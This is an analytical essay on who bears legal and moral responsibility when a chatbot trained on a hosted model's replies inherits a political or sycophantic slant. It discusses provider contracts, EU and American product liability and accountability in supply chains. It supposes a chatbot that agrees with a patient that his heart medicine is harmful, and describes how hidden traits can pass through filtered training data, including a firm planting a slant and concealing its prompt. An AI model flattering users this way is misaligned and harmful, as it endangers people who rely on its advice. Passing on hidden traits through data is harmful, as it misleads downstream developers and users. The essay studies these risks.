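Section D.3 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms requires the customer to judge whether outputs suit its purpose before using or sharing them. The customer also accepts that outputs may be "inconsistent with Anthropic's views". Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Under both contracts, firm A is responsible if the replies favour one political party.

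The clause about Anthropic's views is partly reasonable. A customer's system prompt can make Claude argue for a position that nobody at Anthropic holds, and training doesn't always produce the behaviour a company wants. But Anthropic also trains Claude on published principles, and the clause makes it harder for a customer to complain that the model departs from them. D.3 requires customers to warn their users about factual errors in outputs, but not about values, and someone who downloads a free dataset may not count as one of A's users.

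Both companies supply their services "as is", so they don't promise that outputs will be accurate or fit for a purpose. OpenAI does promise that its services will broadly match their documentation. If OpenAI promised even-handed political answers in that documentation, a measurable slant might break the promise. But OpenAI separately disclaims responsibility for customer content, which includes outputs.

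Each contract also limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the replies average 500 tokens at an assumed price of $15 per million, A paid about $375 for them, plus a smaller sum for the prompts. If A bought nothing else that year, it could normally recover no more than that total, even if it lost a large client because of the slant. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic applies its limit to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows.

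These limits protect customers too, which weakens the providers' position in disputes over distillation. If an honest customer trained a competing model on Claude's outputs, Anthropic's terms would bar it from claiming lost profits and cap its damages at the customer's fees for the year, though it could still ask for an injunction. OpenAI kept the right to claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its competing-model clause, but its overall cap still applies unless the breach amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, as a deliberate breach might.

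Both providers also give API customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if an outsider sues. It covers claims that outputs infringe intellectual property, but not claims that they are biased or harmful. It may not extend to training data, because OpenAI's *Service terms* exclude outputs that a customer has modified, transformed or used with another company's products, and Anthropic has similar exclusions. Firm B's training could well fall under these exclusions.

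Customers give a broader indemnity in return. Firm A must cover OpenAI against outside claims related to A's inputs and outputs, and the cap doesn't apply. If a user of C's chatbot sued OpenAI over something the chatbot had learned from A's replies, OpenAI could ask A to pay. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims about the customer's inputs and about forbidden uses, including training a competing model.

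Ordinary users get even less protection than firm A does. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 tools, collected between January and May 2025. Most of the tools came from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. At least two people coded each set of terms.

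| Term | Share of the 86 tools |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Rules out some categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% |
| Requires arbitration for at least some disputes | 54.7% |

Seventy-five of the tools require users to indemnify the company, but only two companies promise to indemnify users when an output infringes copyright. Newman and Sawicki estimate that a typical user who won a case would probably receive at most $100.

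The study left out four enterprise products and five cloud services, so its percentages describe public terms for ordinary users better than contracts like firm A's. It also measured only the wording of the terms, not what happens in court. Newman and Sawicki recommend that lawmakers void some of these terms and consider penalties for using them, because companies often keep unenforceable terms that discourage people from suing.

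Firm B took the dataset under whatever licence A attached, and common licences such as MIT disclaim all warranties. Firm C is B's customer, so it has a better chance of negotiating. It could ask B to promise that B has tested the chatbot for political slant and will retrain it if C finds any.

### Negligence and product liability

Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law recognises. A one-sided answer about immigration usually causes no such harm to the person who receives it.

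A slant on personal questions could do more damage. Suppose the replies taught the chatbot to agree with whatever users say about their health. A man tells it that his heart medicine is poisoning him, it agrees, and he stops taking it and has a heart attack. His lawyer would ask whether B had read a sample of the replies and tested the chatbot on medical conversations. If other developers routinely run such tests, B would look careless for not running them.

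The man's claim against firm A would be harder. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. An American appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Firm A could cite that case, but the firm commissioned and filtered every reply, which is more than an ordinary publisher does.

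American courts have been more willing to treat a chatbot as a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with chatbot characters. In 2025 a federal judge let his mother pursue product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over ideas the characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. The ruling was preliminary and decided only what the mother could try to prove. A provider whose model only wrote training text is further from the finished product than Google allegedly was.

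The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that customers use over a network.

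The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. They depend on national laws, and not every country has one ready. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Austrian government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). National courts generally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, so people in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

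If B released its chatbot before that date, the 1985 directive still applies, unless B later modifies the chatbot substantially. Retraining could count as a substantial modification if it created a new hazard that B hadn't foreseen in its first risk assessment.

The table shows how the two legal systems would probably classify each item in the case. The American column is based on the two decisions above, and other courts may disagree with them.

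| Item | Product under the EU directive? | Product in American law? |
|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 replies | Probably not | Probably not |
| The chatbot | Yes | Possibly, for defects in its design |
| A single answer | No, but it can be evidence that the chatbot is defective | Probably not |

The dataset is the least certain of the three. The European Parliament and Council exclude information, such as e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. But their definition of a component includes any "intangible" item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. A claimant could argue that B integrated the replies into its chatbot by training on them. B could answer that training changed the chatbot's weights and left no file of replies inside it. Weights that a developer releases without software to run them raise a similar doubt, because they might count as either information or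 software.

### Who would pay for an injury?

In the heart medicine case, firm B is the manufacturer and the obvious defendant under the EU rules. It couldn't reduce what it owes the injured man by blaming A, although it could try to recover money from anyone else who was liable. Its contract with C couldn't limit the man's rights either. A warning that the chatbot may give bad advice wouldn't be enough to make a defective chatbot safe.

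Firm C is also liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the chatbot. If it just distributes B's branded product, it is liable only when no manufacturer, importer or similar party in the EU can be identified and C fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If this exclusion covered B's release and C built the chatbot into a commercial product, the injured man could sue C but not B.

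The hosted model's provider would probably not be liable. If C had used the hosted model directly, the provider's software would have run inside C's product, and the provider might be liable as the maker of a defective component. But B trained a separate model on the hosted model's replies, so C's product does not contain the provider's software, though it may have some of the hosted model's dispositions.

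Poor records would give firm B only limited protection. A court can order B to disclose relevant evidence and must presume the chatbot defective if B fails to comply. B can't disclose a record of the replies' origin that it never had. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

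A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence might not protect B, because the defect is the chatbot's dangerous agreement with patients, which B might have found by testing the chatbot. That applies even if subliminal learning left no sign of the trait in the data and B could never have traced the behaviour to the replies. Countries may also remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

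The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't compensate them for a political slant, discrimination or purely financial loss alone, though other laws may cover the last two. If an employer used C's chatbot to choose between applicants and the chatbot favoured one ethnic group, discrimination law would normally apply to the employer, who made the decision.

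In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases such as discrimination in recruitment. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act's training-data summary may show which model wrote the data, but it doesn't provide compensation.

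### The problem of many hands

Someone can be morally responsible for a harm that no court would compensate. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

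In *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, Nissenbaum (1996) described habits that make it hard to hold anyone accountable for software, such as treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. She also criticised companies for claiming full ownership of their software while refusing liability for it. Hosted models differ slightly, because the provider keeps ownership of the model, gives the customer ownership of the outputs and refuses liability for both.

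Nissenbaum wrote mainly about people who worked on one system and could in principle find one another. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems built from the services of several companies. Each company may know its direct supplier and customer but little about anyone further away, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". Firm C knows B but may never have heard of A. The provider knows A as an account holder and has no particular reason to know that C exists.

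Four tests help to divide responsibility in such a chain:

- **Control:** did the party make a choice that helped put the slant there?
- **Knowledge:** did it know of the slant, or could it have found out with reasonable effort?
- **Benefit:** does it gain from the data or the chatbot?
- **Ability to correct:** can it remove the slant or limit the damage now?

Control and knowledge, which resemble Thompson's criteria, matter most for blame. Benefit and the ability to correct matter more when deciding who should repair the chatbot and pay for the work. A party can have a duty to repair something without having done anything wrong, as when a car maker recalls a model over a fault nobody could have predicted.

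### Three ways to assign responsibility

The simplest view is that B, the student's developer, is responsible for the student. B chose to use A's replies, decided how much of the training mix they would form, and could test the result before anyone else used it. It could also have added better examples, as Conmy did in the China experiment. Holding B responsible also gives users one company to complain to and B a reason to reject datasets with poor records.

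But B can only choose well if it has the relevant facts. If A withheld its system prompt and the provider withheld what it knew about the model, B lacked information that both could easily have supplied. A rule that blames only B gives A and the provider no reason to disclose more. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Newman and Sawicki apply her idea to users who must pay for copyright infringement by AI tools. A small developer that trains on a badly documented dataset could end up in a similar position.

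Others would assign the provider some of the responsibility, because it trained the dispositions into the model and knows far more than its customers about how it did so. The provider is also in the best position to prevent repeated harm. One hosted model may generate replies for thousands of datasets, so correcting a slant in it improves new datasets without each customer having to discover the problem.

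The provider can reply that it built its model for its own services, not to train other developers' models. It also can't tell what most customers intend. If DeepSeek had Claude write evasive political replies, as Anthropic alleges, DeepSeek is responsible for the evasion. The complaint about secrecy is also weaker against a provider that publishes the principles it trains on, although publishing them doesn't show whether the model follows them.

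On a third view, each party is responsible for what it could see and change: A for its prompt, B for its tests, C for how it deployed the chatbot, and the provider for its model. This fits the ordinary idea that blame requires some control and some knowledge.

This view's weakness is that a firm could avoid responsibility by not looking. B could decline to read the replies, and A could delete its prompt. Everyone might do their part reasonably well and still produce a slanted chatbot that nobody had to fix. The view works only if it holds each party responsible for what it could have learned with reasonable effort, and requires someone to repair the chatbot even when nobody is to blame. With those two additions, it handles the case better than either of the other views, though people will disagree about how much effort is reasonable for a three-person team.

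### Does a ban excuse the provider?

If the provider's terms forbid training a competing chatbot on its outputs and A made the replies for that purpose, the provider can fairly object to taking the blame for a use it tried to prevent. It is less responsible than a provider that sold outputs for that purpose.

The ban is a weaker excuse when the provider knows that people ignore it. Anthropic has counted millions of exchanges that it attributes to distillation, so it can foresee that Claude's dispositions will reach other companies' models. Foreseeing misuse doesn't make a company responsible for everything that follows, but it is a reason to take easy precautions, such as publishing the results of tests for political slant.

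A competing-model clause protects the provider's business. It isn't a precaution against slant, and it gives no information about the model's values. OpenAI lets customers train classifiers on its outputs for their own use, and a slanted model can produce a slanted content filter. Customers who use the outputs as the terms allow need the same facts about the model as firm B does, so the provider's duty to disclose known slants doesn't depend on whether B's use was permitted.

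DeepSeek permits distillation, so it can't say in its defense that it forbade the use. But it would be perverse to judge DeepSeek more harshly overall for that permission, because the permission lets publishers say openly which model they used.

The excuse fails if a provider secretly makes its replies worse for a customer it suspects of distillation, as American agencies have recommended, because the provider would then have created the fault on purpose. It might feel justified in harming the distiller, but it could also harm the users of a chatbot trained on those replies, who broke no promise to the provider.

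### If the slant is visible

Suppose the replies about immigration repeatedly use one party's vocabulary. If one reply in ten in the whole dataset is obviously slanted, someone who reads 50 replies at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The table applies the four tests to this version of the case.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Ability to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
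| Firm A | High: chose the questions, system prompt and filters | High: could read its own data | Small: gave the data away | Partial: can replace the file but not recall copies |
| Firm B | High: chose the dataset | High: could read the replies and test the chatbot | High: is paid for the chatbot | High: can retrain |
| Firm C | Some: chose the chatbot and its instructions | Some: can test the chatbot but hasn't seen the data | High: uses the chatbot in its business | Some: can change the instructions or the supplier |
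| Provider | Some: trained the teacher | Low about the dataset, higher about its own model | Small: A's fees | Low for the chatbot, high for future outputs |

A was wrong to publish the data without checking it, and B was wrong to train on it without reading it, which would have been easy. Each party's blame doesn't shrink as more people share it, so B can't reduce its own by pointing to A. Similarly, a restaurant that serves spoiled fish is still at fault even if the fishmonger sold it that way.

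A would have done little wrong if it had labelled the dataset honestly, for example as "replies written from one party's point of view, for research on persuasion". B would then have trained a general chatbot on material that A had described as partisan. If A had instead called the slanted replies neutral, it would deserve more of the blame, although B could still have read them.

The provider's share of the responsibility depends on where the slant came from. A can test this by sending the same questions to the same model without the system prompt. If the slant disappears, A's instructions caused it and the provider bears little responsibility. If it remains, the provider's training is the more likely source, although A's choice of questions may still have contributed. The provider's share then also depends on whether it knew about the slant and told its customers.

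Firm C did the least to cause the slant, but its users are the first to encounter it. C should have asked the chatbot a few political questions before launch, preferably in pairs that differ only in the party they mention. Once users complain, C can no longer say it didn't know. If it then keeps the chatbot running unchanged for six months because switching suppliers costs money, it becomes responsible for the slanted answers users receive in that time.

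### If inspection could not find the slant

Suppose every reply looks balanced, and A and B both had careful people read thousands of them, but B's chatbot still favours one party after training on the file. Experiments with filtered data suggest this can happen, and it is most likely if B's chatbot started from the same model that wrote the replies.

Neither A nor B is to blame for failing to see the slant in the text. But B could have found it by testing the finished chatbot, just as researchers in the experiments on hidden transfer detected the trait by questioning the student model. B therefore had a duty to run such tests, which don't require knowing where a slant came from. B deserves little or no blame if it ran sensible political tests and the chatbot passed, but it deserves some if it relied only on the data looking clean.

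Firm A's responsibility depends on its system prompt. In the owl experiment, a prompt gave the teacher a preference that later passed to the student through lists of numbers. A might have told the hosted model to support one political party, then deleted every reply that showed this support, hoping to keep the good writing without the politics. The remaining replies would look clean, and nobody else would know what A had done. A would have chosen the prompt and known what it said, so if it hid the prompt, it would be more to blame than anyone else in the chain. If A had instead asked for neutrality and published its record, it would have done nearly everything anyone could ask.

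If the slant came from the hosted model, the provider may be the only party able to find out why. It can test the model, examine its training data and compare earlier versions. If it knew of the slant and said nothing, it is more to blame than a firm that used the replies in good faith, even if it had banned that use. If it didn't know, it should investigate once someone shows it good evidence. The provider needn't repair B's chatbot, but it should correct its own model or disclose the problem publicly so that other customers can check their data.

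C has to test the chatbot with the same system prompt it will use in public, because Nief and colleagues found that a hidden trait can appear under one prompt and largely disappear under another. B may have tested it honestly with a different prompt. If C finds the slant, it should tell B, which can retrain, and B should tell A, which can add a warning to the dataset card. A also has to warn anyone it can find who has merged its replies into other datasets.

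The chatbot may be slanted even if everyone took reasonable care. In that case nobody deserves blame, but its users still need a better chatbot. B should pay for the retraining, because it profits from the chatbot and is the only party that can change its weights. The European Parliament and Council reason similarly about physical injuries, treating liability without fault as the fair way to share the risks of modern technology. B can also spread the cost across its customers, whereas an individual user who received slanted advice can't.
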